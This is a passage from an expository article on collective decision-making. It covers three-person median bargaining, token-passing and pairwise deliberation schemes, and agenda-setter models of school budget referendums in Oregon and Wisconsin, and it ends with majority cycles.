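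Truthful bargaining may also fail if members can pay each other. Suppose 9 stands and B proposes first. B and C agree that B will propose 6. A votes sincerely and supports 6 over 9. C votes against it, gets the floor and moves to end. B accepts, and the group finishes at 6 over A's objection. Compared with 4, C is 2 steps better off and B is 2 steps worse off.

If a step is worth the same to B and C, C's gain equals B's loss, so the deal leaves nothing to share. The deal leaves nothing to share for any such pair on a median graph, because no other point has a smaller combined distance to the two members than the median. But if a step is worth twice as much to C as to B, then in B's units C gains 4 and B loses 2, and any payment from C to B between 2 and 4 leaves both better off.

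The protection against pairs also depends on members judging by distance. In Buechel's square, two members prefer the same corner to the median, so both would gain from replacing the median with that corner.

### What the members need to know

A member who misjudges another member's ideal point can change the outcome. Suppose the status quo is 9, A proposes first, and A wrongly thinks that B's ideal point is 2. A proposes 2, and B supports it over 9. C then proposes 4, and B votes for 4 over 2, which shows A the mistake. The group can still finish at 4.

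A mistake in the other direction, where A overestimates the number B wants, is harder to correct. Suppose A thinks B wants 6, so A proposes 6 and it passes. C then moves to end the bargaining. A believes 6 is the median and sees no reason to continue, so A votes to end. B votes against ending, but because the votes are simultaneous, A can't learn from B's vote until the bargaining has ended at 6. C therefore has a reason to persuade A beforehand that B wants a higher number than B really does.

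Collecting the members' ideal points and taking the median would avoid this. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) notes that this rule is strategyproof on a line, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. If A reports 0 instead of 1, the median is still 4. If A reports a number above 4, the median can only move away from A's ideal point. No member has to know anything about the other two. But someone has to collect the reports and apply the rule, whereas Goel and Lee want the members to reach the decision through their own motions and votes.

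*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* uses a game in which two bargainers each name a point, and the result is the median of those two points and the fallback. On a median graph, it is a subgame perfect equilibrium for bargainers to name their true ideal points in every round. The number of rounds is fixed, so the proof can work backwards from the last one. Each round ends as soon as both bargainers have named a point, so neither can stall.

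### Straight-line distance in a plane

Truthful bargaining fails more seriously when members judge by straight-line distance in a plane. The only shortest path between two points is then the line segment between them, so two members share a preferred point only if they lie in exactly the same direction from the standing decision.

Suppose P wants (0,0), Q wants (4,0) and R wants (0,4), and the standing decision is (3,3). The segments from (3,3) to their ideal points meet only at (3,3), so nobody has a bargaining point. Under truthful bargaining, the proposer moves to end the bargaining and the others accept.

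| Straight-line distance to | (3,3) | (2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| P, at (0,0) | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| Q, at (4,0) | 3.16 | 2.83 |
| R, at (0,4) | 3.16 | 2.83 |

All three would be better off at (2,2). Any proposer could propose it, win unanimously, keep the turn and then move to end. The others would accept, because nobody has a bargaining point at (2,2) either. Since departing from truthful bargaining pays, truthful bargaining is not an equilibrium in this case.

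Starting from a member's ideal point does not help. If Q's ideal point, (4,0), is the standing decision and P proposes first, the directions from (4,0) to P's and R's ideal points differ. Again nobody has a bargaining point, so truthful bargaining ends at once with Q's favourite. Unless the three ideal points lie on one line, bargaining ends at once from every permitted start, so the random draw that picks the first standing decision also determines the final one.

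P can do much better by proposing (0,0), P's own ideal point. R is 4 away from it and 5.66 away from (4,0), so R votes for it and it passes. Q then gets the floor but has nothing to propose, because no point meets the definition of a bargaining point. Q moves to end, and the others accept, so (0,0) is the outcome. On a median graph, Q would have had a partner for a countermotion.

Counting distance in steps along a grid removes the problem. From (3,3), P and Q then share (3,2), (3,1) and (3,0). With straight-line distance, a broader definition of a bargaining point would allow motions like (2,2), but the theorem would still not hold in general, because a group in the plane usually has no Condorcet winner.

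### Later work on small groups

Later papers that cite the three-person result mostly study other kinds of groups, or assume what a group will decide. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) study small groups that choose between two alternatives. In one of their models, a group picks the alternative with the smaller total distance to its members. One member with a strong preference can then prevail over two with weak ones, which sincere majority voting would not allow. Goel and colleagues suggest persuasion as the reason, but they do not derive the choice from strategic motions and votes.

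Dharan, Guru and Sun (2023), in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*, test how much such an assumption matters for pairs. They simulated 300 people on a line, with a new random pair bargaining over the current decision at each of ten steps. In one version each pair reached the Nash bargaining solution, and in another the result shifted towards whichever of the two was more selfish. Over 1,000 runs, the average total distance to the final decision was 1.16 times the smallest possible in the first version and a worse 1.24 times in the second, which is above the theoretical limit of 1.208 for pairs who reach the Nash solution. The simulation has no votes and no outvoted proposer, so it is only indirect evidence about groups of three.

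*Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (Tu and Goel, 2026) considers people who hesitate to move far from the current decision, perhaps because large changes take effort or invite conflict. In its model, two people on a line first shift their stated positions towards the current decision and then bargain, so they go only part of the way to the median of their two ideal points and the current decision. If the current decision is 9 and the anchoring strength is one half, A and B would move to 6.5 instead of 4. For pairs this mainly slows the process, because later pairs can continue from 6.5. In the three-person process, the same half-step would make it C's turn to propose with the decision at 6.5, and C could keep proposing to end there.

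## Chaining small-group decisions into one for a large group

Goel and Lee designed the three-person process as one step in a decision for thousands of people. They link the groups with tokens, which work like votes that people can pass on.

### Passing tokens

1. Each of the *n* participants starts with one token.
2. Chance picks three tokens, returning each before picking the next. The people holding them form a group.
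3. The group uses the three-person process to choose one participant, who can be anyone in the crowd.
4. The three tokens go to that participant.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until one participant holds every token. That person's opinion becomes the crowd's decision.

People without tokens never enter a group by random draw, but a later group can still choose one of them and give that person its tokens. People with many tokens take part in many groups. If someone holds two of a group's three tokens, the median is that person's opinion, so they win the third.

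Because tokens can only go to participants, the crowd must include someone at the median of every possible group. This is true on a line, where the middle person of any three is in the group. But D, E and F, who were choosing an ice cream, could settle on (3,2) only if someone in the crowd wanted exactly that. Goel and Lee therefore require the participants' opinions themselves to form a median graph.

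Their Theorem 6.3 then gives two guarantees. For any constant *c* of at least 2, both hold with probability at least 1 − (*n* log *n*)/*n*ᶜ:

- The number of groups is at most proportional to *c n* log² *n*, or an average of about log² *n* per participant, up to a constant factor.
- The total distance from the decision to all participants exceeds the smallest possible total by a fraction at most proportional to √(*c* log *n*/*n*).

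The error therefore shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

### Why the larger side usually wins

A line drawn between two neighbouring columns or rows of a grid divides the crowd into two sides. The distance between two opinions is the number of such lines that separate them. Other median graphs have similar divisions. The median of three people is always on the side that has at least two of them, so Goel and Lee can analyse each division as a contest between two sides.

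Suppose one side holds *i* of the *n* tokens. It gains a token if three random draws yield two of its tokens and one of the other side's, which has probability 3*i*²(*n* − *i*)/*n*³. It loses one with probability 3*i*(*n* − *i*)²/*n*³. When the count changes, the odds of a gain to a loss are *i* to *n* − *i*, so the larger side tends to grow. The count follows a random walk that ends when one side holds all *n* tokens.

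The chance *h*(*i*) that a side with *i* tokens eventually wins them all equals the chance of getting at most *i* − 1 heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This is because the odds imply that *h*(*i* + 1) − *h*(*i*) is (*n* − *i*)/*i* times *h*(*i*) − *h*(*i* − 1), and the number of ways to get *i* heads is also (*n* − *i*)/*i* times the number of ways to get *i* − 1 heads.

In a crowd of 100, a side with 40 people wins about 2.2% of the time. In a crowd of 1,000, a side with 400 wins less than once in a billion trials. If the sides are nearly equal, the smaller one may well win, but this adds little to the total distance. But the scheme is unreliable for very small crowds. If A, B and C were the whole crowd, it would choose B's opinion only half the time.

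Goel and Lee also consider a square grid with an odd number *k* of points on each side and nine people at every point. The final decision is the exact middle with probability above 99.4%, however large the grid is. The people to the left of the middle column fall short of half the crowd by 9*k*/2, and the number of heads in the coin tosses has a standard deviation of about 3*k*/2. The decision therefore falls to the left of the middle only if the number of heads is at least three standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 0.135%. The decision can miss the middle in four directions, so the total probability of a miss is about 0.54%. With one person at each point, the shortfall would be one standard deviation, and the decision would often be a point next to the middle.

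Goel and Lee also simulated the simpler vote from *Triadic Consensus*, in which a group can only choose one of its own members. On a 21-by-21 grid with five tokens per participant, the centre won 44.7% of 1,000 runs, and the middle nine points together won 99.6%. By the same coin-toss calculation, the full process would choose the exact centre about 95% of the time.

### Why nobody gains by giving ground early

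A participant cares about the crowd's decision, so it could be worthwhile to accept a worse result in one group to improve the results in later ones. Suppose B, who wants 4, is in a group with A and C, and much of the crowd wants 1. B could help C send the group's tokens to someone who wants 9, hoping that this will pull later groups upwards.

The table compares a later group when one of these tokens is at 4 and when it is at 9. It also shows what would happen if groups took averages instead of medians.

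| Other two positions | Median with 4 | Median with 9 | Average with 4 | Average with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 1 and 6 | 4 | 6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 6 and 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7.7 |

B's plan would work in the first row if the result were an average, because 3.7 is closer to 4 than 2 is. With medians, a token at 9 either changes nothing or moves the result away from B.

Goel and Lee prove the general result in Lemmas I.9 to I.11. Let *x* be the only participant who might depart from truthful bargaining.

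1. Run the scheme twice with the same random choice of tokens at every step. In the truthful run *x* bargains truthfully, and in the other run *x* does anything else.
2. At the start, every token has the same position in both runs.
3. Suppose that each token's position in the truthful run lies on a shortest path from *x* to its position in the other run. Lemma I.11 shows that the next group's median in the truthful run then lies on a shortest path from *x* to the corresponding median in the other run.
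4. If *x* is in the group, departing from truthful bargaining can only move the result from that median to a point further from *x*, as the proof for a single group showed. The condition in step 3 therefore still holds after each group.
5. When one participant holds all the tokens, the decision in the truthful run is at least as close to *x* as the decision in the other run.

This is true for every sequence of random choices, so *x* cannot gain even by gambling on a favourable one. Because the gap in the single-group proof remains, the argument establishes a Nash equilibrium for the whole chain but not a subgame perfect one. Stalling also does more harm in a chain, because the next group cannot form until the current one has decided, so one group that never finishes holds up the entire crowd.

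### Why pairs do worse

Groups of two would be easier to organise, but Goel and Lee prove that pairs cannot match this accuracy under an axiom called local consistency. The axiom requires a pair's decision, which may be random, to lie between the two opinions and to depend only on their positions relative to each other.

The line segment between two people's opinions is symmetric, so the axiom makes their expected decision the midpoint. Moving both of their tokens to the midpoint leaves the average position of all tokens unchanged. The expected final decision is therefore the group's average opinion, which can be far from its median.

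Suppose 101 people want 0 and one person wants each whole number from 1 to 100. The median is 0, with a total distance of 5,050. The average is about 25.1, with a total distance of about 5,681, or 9/8 as much. Choosing randomly around the average cannot reduce the expected total, because total distance on a line is a convex function. The limit of 9/8 for such crowds holds regardless of how many pairs meet or in what order.

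The gap is even larger in a simpler example. If 99 people want 0 and one wants 1, the average is 0.01, so the dissenter's opinion must win with probability 1%. The expected total distance is 0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98, almost twice the minimum of 1. Adopting the opinion of a randomly chosen participant would do equally well. In groups of three, the dissenter's chance of winning would be only that of flipping 99 tails in a row.

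### The previous decision as a third voter

*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* also uses pairs, but gives each pair a fallback. The first fallback is one participant's ideal point. In each round, two random people bargain, and their decision becomes the fallback for the next pair. As with D and E, on a median graph each pair agrees on the median of their two ideal points and the fallback.

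On a yes-or-no question, for example, the two people adopt an answer if they both want it. If they disagree, the fallback stays, so it is in effect the tie-breaking vote.

Let *f* be the share of the crowd that wants yes. If the current decision is no, it changes to yes with probability *f*², and if it is yes, it changes to no with probability (1 − *f*)². In the long run, the decision is therefore yes with probability *f*²/(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²). The table compares this with the other two procedures for a crowd of 100.

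| People in the minority | Minority wins: pairs without a fallback | Minority wins: pairs with a fallback, long run | Minority wins: groups of three with tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2% | Below 0.01% |
| 30 | 30% | 15.5% | Below 0.01% |
| 40 | 40% | 30.8% | 2.2% |

For pairs with a fallback, the worst case is a minority of about 29%. It wins 14.3% of the time, so the expected share of people on the losing side is 35% instead of 29%, about 1.21 times the minimum. Any median graph can be represented as a set of yes-or-no questions, with the distance between two points equal to the number of questions they answer differently. The same limit therefore applies to all median graphs, so the expected total distance in the long run is at most 1.208 times the smallest possible. Nine rounds are enough to bring the guarantee below 1.22 for a group of any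 size.

Unlike the error in the token scheme, this error does not disappear as the crowd grows. Even with a fallback, the ratio can still exceed 9/8. In the example with 101 people at 0, the long-run ratio is about 1.14. The fallback helps most against small minorities because they rarely supply both members of a pair.

Pairs with a fallback have practical advantages over the token scheme. They can adopt a compromise that is nobody's ideal point, and nobody needs to know the rest of the crowd's positions. If a pair fails to agree, the fallback stays in place and the next pair can start.

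*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* also shows why the process needs several rounds and uses pairs. Any procedure that stops at the median of three participants' ideal points has a worst-case ratio of at least 1.316. Bargaining among everyone at once is no better than choosing a participant at random. If some people want 0 and others want 1, any move away from the fallback hurts somebody, so the group stays there.

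The truthfulness theorem described earlier applies to pairs who report their ideal points to a rule that computes the median. Its logic is easy to follow for yes-or-no questions. On each question, a false report can never help, because it either makes no difference or favours the answer the person does not want, and any effect lasts only until a later pair agrees on that question. The theorem does not establish that two people in an actual conversation would reach the same median.

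In one version of the simulations by Dharan and colleagues, the more selfish person in each pair pulled the result their way, and the average shift was roughly a tenth of the line's length. The average error stopped falling after about one round because every new pair added a new shift. In another version, people moved their own ideal points towards their partner's and towards the fallback after bargaining. The average ratio was 1.17, almost the same as the 1.16 for exact bargaining. At most 20 of the 300 people took part in a run, so these changes of mind hardly affected the whole crowd.

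### When the median loses a majority vote

Both procedures are meant to reach the median, which can lose a majority vote in a larger group, as in the earlier example of five members and three yes-or-no questions. If yes and no are swapped in that example, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the members' ideal points are 100, 010, 001, 111 and 111. The median is 111, and its total distance to these points is 6, compared with 9 for 000.

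| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 against 111 | 100, 010, 001 | 111, 111 | None |
| 111 against 100 | 111, 111 | 100 | 010, 001 |
| 100 against 000 | 100, 111, 111 | 010, 001 | None |

The median loses to 000, which loses to 100, which loses to the median, so the three options form a cycle. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same example in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* to illustrate Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters prefer the option that reverses the majority's answer on every issue.

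They also point out that only the issue-by-issue majority, here 111, could be a Condorcet winner, because a proposal that goes against the majority on any issue loses to the same proposal with that answer changed. In general, deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard, so probably no fast method works for every case. However, the issue-by-issue majority is guaranteed to be a Condorcet winner if at least three quarters of the voters agree on each issue, whereas here only three fifths do.

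*Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, like Goel and Lee, cites Clearwater and colleagues for the claim that voters on a median graph always have a Condorcet winner. The example shows that this is false when members judge by distance. Clearwater and colleagues prove their result for a different kind of preference, and note that single-peaked preferences on a median graph guarantee only a "local" Condorcet winner. In the example, 111 is a local winner because it beats each of its neighbours (110, 101 and 011) by three votes to two.

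The token scheme would almost certainly still choose 111 in a large crowd with similar opinions. Suppose each of the five members is replaced by 200 people who share that member's opinions, and one person is added at each of the four unoccupied positions so that every median is somebody's opinion. On each issue, 602 of these 1,004 people want yes. By the coin-toss calculation, the scheme has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of ending anywhere but 111. Yet 000 would beat 111 by 601 to 403 in a direct vote.

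Theorem 6.3 therefore guarantees a small total distance, but not that a majority would ratify the decision. A move from 111 to 000 would bring most people one step closer to their ideal point but take the 400 people at 111 three steps further from theirs. This conflict cannot arise on a line or a tree, because the exact median there is also a Condorcet winner.

The choice of 111 also depends on the groups being free to combine answers. If they could choose only between 000 and 111, the same tokens would almost certainly end up at 000.

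### Small groups that choose between two options

Recent work studies groups that choose only between two given options, but it assumes that the groups consider how strongly each member feels. It measures a voting rule by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the members' total distance to the winner and the smallest possible total. Without deliberation, no deterministic rule without access to these distances can guarantee a distortion below 3, even with two options.

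To see why, suppose half the voters are at option X and the other half are midway between X and W but lean very slightly towards W. The vote is a tie, so a rule that uses only the votes may choose W. The voters' average distance to W is about 0.75 of the distance between the options, compared with 0.25 for X.

In Goel and colleagues' method, each small group compares two options and backs the one with the smaller total distance to its members. The Copeland rule then combines the groups' choices by picking the option that wins the most pairwise contests. The distortion is at most 4.414 for groups of two and at most 2.78 for groups of three, and it approaches 1 as the groups get larger.

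Limiting each group to two options is essential. Suppose one option is slightly more than 1 away from everyone, and each possible group has a private favourite that is 1 away from its members and 3 away from everyone else. If groups could name any option, each would name its private favourite, and the distortion would be at least 3 for any fixed group size.

Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *Deliberation via Matching*, improve the results of deliberation in pairs by matching only people who disagree. For every two options, the procedure matches as many opposing voters as possible, and each pair backs the option with the smaller total distance from its two members. This guarantees a distortion of at most 3. Without deliberation, rules that use only the results of pairwise votes cannot guarantee a distortion below 3.11, although rules that use full rankings can already reach 3. The gain is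 larger with two options, where matching reduces the distortion from 3 to 2.

In the five-member example, matching members into pairs would reverse the majority vote between 000 and 111. A member at 100 and one at 111 have a total distance of 4 to 000 and 2 to 111, so as a pair they back 111. Two such pairs back 111, and the fifth member votes for 000. As long as each pair's decision counts for more than half of an individual vote, 111 wins.

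## One proposer and one vote, with a fallback if it fails

In Goel and Lee's process, a member who loses a vote can respond with their own motion. In a school budget referendum, voters can usually only accept or reject a proposal written by a school board or superintendent. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much the agenda setter gains from this monopoly over proposals.

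### The setter's problem

The setter proposes a level of spending, *E*. The law fixes the fallback in advance, for example at zero or at last year's spending. Each voter votes for *E* or the fallback, whichever they prefer. Because there is only one vote, sincere and sophisticated voting are the same.

Let *b*ᵢ(*E*) be 1 if voter *i* votes for *E* and 0 if not. With *n* voters, the setter's problem is:

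maximise *E*, subject to *b*₁(*E*) + … + *b*ₙ(*E*) ≥ *n*/2

Indifferent voters vote yes, and the setter knows everyone's preferences. The assumption that officials want the largest possible budget comes from the economist William Niskanen. Romer and Rosenthal note that the motive need not be selfish, since a school superintendent may believe that the community needs better schools. The model changes little if the setter has an ideal point instead, because the setter then proposes that point whenever voters would accept a larger budget.

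### How far the setter can go on a line

If voters judge by distance, the limit depends only on the fallback *q* and the median ideal point *m*. With an odd number of voters, the option nearer the median wins, as in the earlier votes between pairs of numbers. If the proposal and *q* are equally near the median, the proposal passes because indifferent voters vote yes.

Suppose the fallback *q* is below the median *m*. A proposal *p* above *m* then passes if *p* − *m* is at most *m* − *q*, so the highest number that can pass is 2*m* − *q*. If *q* is above *m*, then 2*m* − *q* is the lowest number that can pass. Either way, the proposer picks the number they like best among those that can pass.

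In the running example, the median voter, B, wants 4 and the fallback is 6, so any number from 2 to 6 can pass. A wants 1 and proposes 2. B is equally far from 2 and 6, and votes yes. If B is the proposer, the result is 4. C wants 9 but can do no better than 6, because A and B would reject anything higher.

| Fallback | Numbers that can pass | Result if A proposes | Result if B proposes | Result if C proposes |
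|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 to 9 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

If A proposed 2 in the three-person process, C would lose the vote, propose 4 and win with B's support. Under a single vote, C cannot make a counterproposal, and B cannot hold out for 4 because rejecting 2 brings back 6. A gains 4 steps compared with the fallback, C loses 4, and B gains nothing despite casting the deciding vote. The single vote also prevents the setter from proposing again. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that where majority preferences cycle, a setter who may keep amending what has passed can do even better.

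### Why a worse fallback helps the setter

C wants a large budget and gets 4 when the fallback is 4, 6 when it is 2, and 8 when it is 0. Romer and Rosenthal prove two general versions of this result, and neither requires voters to judge by distance.

If one fallback is at least as good as another for every voter and better for some, the setter can obtain at least as large a budget under the worse fallback (Proposition 1). Anyone who would vote for a proposal over the better fallback would also vote for it over the worse one, so the proposal gets at least as many votes against the worse one.

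Proposition 2 covers fallbacks that voters may rank differently. For example, A prefers a fallback of 1 to a fallback of 3, while B prefers 3. If both fallbacks are spending levels below the median ideal point, and the same taxes would pay for either, the lower one allows at least as large a budget. This is because preferences are single-peaked, so a voter who supports some proposal over the higher fallback must have an ideal point above that fallback. The lower fallback is even worse for this voter, who still votes yes. Lowering the fallback can therefore turn no votes into yes votes, but not the reverse.

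Voters can therefore benefit from letting the setter spend something without their approval. With a fallback of 0, C can pass 8. If C may spend 3 without approval, the fallback is 3 and C can pass only 5, which A and B both prefer to 8.

Romer and Rosenthal apply the same reasoning to a bill before the US Congress in 1976, which would have required every federal programme to be reviewed from zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to control spending, but a fallback of zero strengthens the agency that proposes the budget if most legislators would not want to lose the programme. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a fallback above zero would restrain such an agency better.

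### When the median voter does not decide

The 2*m* − *q* rule requires voters to judge by distance. Suppose the fallback is 0 and A still wants 1 most, but would accept anything up to 9 to avoid having nothing. C can then pass 9 with A's vote while B votes against. The limit depends on the highest value each voter would accept, and the voter with the middle ideal point need not be the one with the middle maximum.

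Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge in a community of three voters. The better the old bridge, the less the department can spend on a new one, but the decisive voter changes several times as the old bridge improves. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a new one so expensive that all three voters would have preferred a cheaper one.

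The old bridge is not a point on the scale of spending on a new one, so adding it to the options can also create a majority cycle. Depending on the old bridge's condition, there may be no Condorcet winner, even though preferences over spending on the new bridge are single-peaked. The single vote still produces a decision, which Romer and Rosenthal count as an advantage of agenda control.

### School budgets in Oregon

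Oregon provided a good test because its law gave school districts very different fallbacks. A district could raise a certain amount of tax each year without asking its voters, and needed their approval for anything more. In simplified form, the amount in year *t* was:

fallback = base × 1.06^(*t* − 1916)

The base depended on the district's spending in 1916. By 1971 the formula had multiplied it by about 25, but many districts had a base at or near zero. Current officials could not change the fallback. If political competition always produced the median voter's preferred budget, the fallback should not affect spending. But if officials used it as a threat, districts with low fallbacks should spend more than otherwise similar districts.

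In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) tested this on 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. Their model predicts a district's proposed spending per student from family income, the cost to a household of each extra dollar per student, the number of students per family, and the fallback. It also allows spending to jump at a threshold, which they interpret as the minimum needed to keep the schools open.

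They estimated the threshold at $211 per student. Proposed spending was 14.3% higher in districts just below it than in districts just above it, and the average first proposal was $957. The threat was real, because in rare cases districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget.

Above the threshold, however, a fallback 10% higher went with proposed spending about 1.8% higher, whereas Proposition 2 predicts that spending will fall or stay the same. Ladha and colleagues note that either direction is possible when turnout is uncertain. Another possible explanation is that districts that spent heavily in 1916 still cared more about schools in 1971, in ways that income and family size do not capture. The data are therefore better evidence for the threat of closure than for a smooth trade-off like 2*m* − *q*.

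Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. It included state aid averaging $229 per student, but the estimates suggest that voters acted as if almost none of this aid existed. Had they known about it, they would have considered nearly every district above the threshold. The setters benefited from this ignorance, and each dollar of aid led to about a dollar of extra spending, with no reduction in local taxes.

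A later change in the law allowed a more direct test. From 1987 through 1990, Oregon had a "safety net" that set the fallback no lower than the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) compared this period with the earlier one and found that the safety net sharply limited setters' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because the districts' 1916 spending cannot explain a change that came in 1987.

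In the model, however, the fallback also protects a setter's earlier gains. If C has passed a budget of 8, then 8 is next year's fallback. A and B would both prefer a smaller budget, but only C can propose one.

Other studies suggest that setters differ in how far they use their power. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, examined Oregon districts that held referendums between 1981 and 1986. Spending depended on both the characteristics of the median voter and the decisions of school boards and administrators. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) covers 544 districts in New York State in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

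### When voters know less than the setter

The basic model assumes that voters know the fallback if a proposal fails. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, studies the case where only the proposer knows it. Voters can then learn about the fallback from the proposal, and the proposer has to take this into account when choosing what to propose.

Voters may also not know what else the proposer could have proposed. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), only the proposer knows which policies are viable. The responder would approve a viable policy chosen at random, but may distrust one the proposer selected. The responder may therefore reject the proposal, even though both sides could have gained from some other viable policy.

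Some referendums leave the fallback open. *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy-Making* (Heese) studies votes that can block an extreme policy but otherwise let the policymaker choose, so a rejection only narrows the policymaker's options.

### When the setter can ask again

A setter who knew who would vote and how they would vote would never lose. In Ladha and colleagues' sample, only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget on the first vote. Another 25 passed one on the second vote, 13 on the third and four on the fourth.

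In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended the model to uncertain turnout and a series of elections. Voters in this version do not consider that the setter may try again. A setter who wants the highest average budget starts with a large proposal and reduces it after each defeat, since losing an early vote does little harm.

This strategy is much less effective if voters expect the next proposal. Suppose the fallback is 0 and the setter wants the largest possible budget but is unsure of the median voter's ideal point. The table shows the average budget in two cases, ignoring any loss from delay.

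| Procedure | Median is 3 or 4, equally likely | Median is 2 (70% likely) or 5 (30% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 6 | 4 |
| Two votes, voters ignore the second | 7 | 5.8 |
| Two votes, voters anticipate the second | 6 | 4.6 |

In the first case, a median voter at 3 accepts proposals up to 6, and one at 4 accepts proposals up to 8. With one vote, the setter proposes 6, because 8 would pass only half the time. With two votes, if voters ignore the second when casting the first, the setter can try 8 and then 6. But a voter at 4 who knows that 6 comes next rejects 8, because 6 is closer, so the second vote doesn't help the setter.

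In the second case, the setter's cautious proposal is 4. A median voter at 5 who expects 4 after a rejection will accept up to 6. The 2*m* − *q* rule still applies, but *q* is now the expected next proposal instead of the legal fallback: 2 × 5 − 4 = 6. The setter can therefore propose 6 first, then 4 if 6 fails.

The chance to revise can also hurt the setter. In the first case, suppose the median is 4 with a probability of 90%. A single vote on 8 then gives the setter 7.2 on average. If the setter can keep making new proposals and everyone is patient, a voter at 4 can wait for 6, and the setter may end up with only 6. The economist Ronald Coase described the same problem for a monopolist selling a durable good, whose customers wait for the price to fall. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, shows that the setter can avoid this problem if the possible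 ideal points are far enough apart, as in the second case.

Evdokimov also finds that a setter can sometimes gain from a rule that requires more votes. The setter's cautious proposal must then be lower to satisfy a more reluctant voter. If the cautious proposal were 3 instead of 4, the voter at 5 would accept a first proposal of 7 instead of 6. The setter again gains because the alternative to the current proposal is worse for the voter.

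Howard Rosenthal returned to repeated votes with William Zame in *Sequential Referenda with Sophisticated Voters* (2022), which drops the assumption that voters ignore later proposals. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022), Ali, Kartik and Kleiner place that paper in a literature that mostly covers two rounds and focuses on setters who start high and come down. They show that starting low can be better if bargaining can continue indefinitely.

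Suppose the setter wants exactly 10, the fallback is 0, and the median voter wants either 4 or 6. The setter first proposes 2. A voter at 4 accepts because they expect every later proposal to be 10, which is worse for them than the fallback. A voter at 6 is equally far from 2 and 10, so they are willing to reject 2 and accept 10. Once 2 has failed, the setter knows that the median is 6 and has no reason to offer less than 10. If there is a 90% chance that the median is 6, the setter gets 9.2 on average, compared with 9 from a single vote on 10 and 8 from a proposal that is certain to pass.

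Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. It also works with a committee that decides by majority, as long as the setter learns only whether a proposal passed. Their general model has other equilibria in which the setter lowers its proposals step by step and, if patient, may get much less, so the outcome depends on what both sides expect.

Oregon's setters did not follow either pattern closely. Of the 42 districts whose first proposal failed, 16 proposed the same amount again and three asked for slightly more. The other 23 asked for less, but only 10 cut the proposal by more than 2%. The average proposal fell from $985 to $973 per student. Ladha and colleagues found no clear evidence that setters planned a falling series or learned from the size of a defeat, although they had few repeated votes to study.

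Turnout may explain why such small concessions were enough. Ladha and colleagues cite a survey by Daniel Rubinfeld in a Michigan district where voters rejected a school budget and then passed an identical one. More people voted the second time, especially women with school-age children, who tended to support the budget. A first defeat may make the schools seem more likely to close and bring out the people who fear that most.

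Repeated votes have become common in Wisconsin. In February and April 2025, 36 of the 94 school referendum questions there were new attempts at proposals that voters had rejected within the previous two years, and 17 of the 36 passed, according to Wisconsin Policy Forum's *Voters Approve Majority of Referenda Even as "Retry" Efforts Increase* (2025). Since 1990, 200 of 284 repeated efforts to fund school operations have eventually succeeded. These figures do not show how often districts asked for less and how often they found more supportive voters. The Mauston district won on its third attempt, after telling voters that it would otherwise have to dissolve.

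Under a 2018 Wisconsin law, a district that loses a vote on operating funds cannot benefit for three years from any increase in the state's minimum revenue limit, unless it wins a later vote. The Wisconsin Policy Forum suggests this may be one reason districts now try again more often. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law would also increase the amount voters are willing to approve, because it makes rejection more costly.

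## One proposer and a chain of votes

In the school referendums, a setter could try again after a defeat, but a budget that passed was final for the year. Under other rules, each motion that passes becomes the new standing decision, and the setter can then propose a change to it. A chain of such votes can lead a group to an outcome that would lose badly in a direct vote against the starting point.

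### Majority cycles

These chains depend on majority cycles. Majority preferences form a cycle if a series of options, each of which beats the one before, leads back to where it began. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, three voters and a setter who has no vote:

| | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
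|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

Majorities prefer *w* to *x*, *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *w*, which completes the cycle. Majorities also prefer *y* to *w* and *z* to *x*. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but different voters make up the majority at each step of the cycle.

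Suppose *z* is the standing decision and everyone votes sincerely. The setter proposes *y*, which beats *z*, then *x*, which beats *y*, and finally *w*, which beats *x*. Each motion passes by two votes to one. The setter ends up with *w*, their favourite policy, even though all three voters prefer *z* to it.

### From almost any point to almost any other

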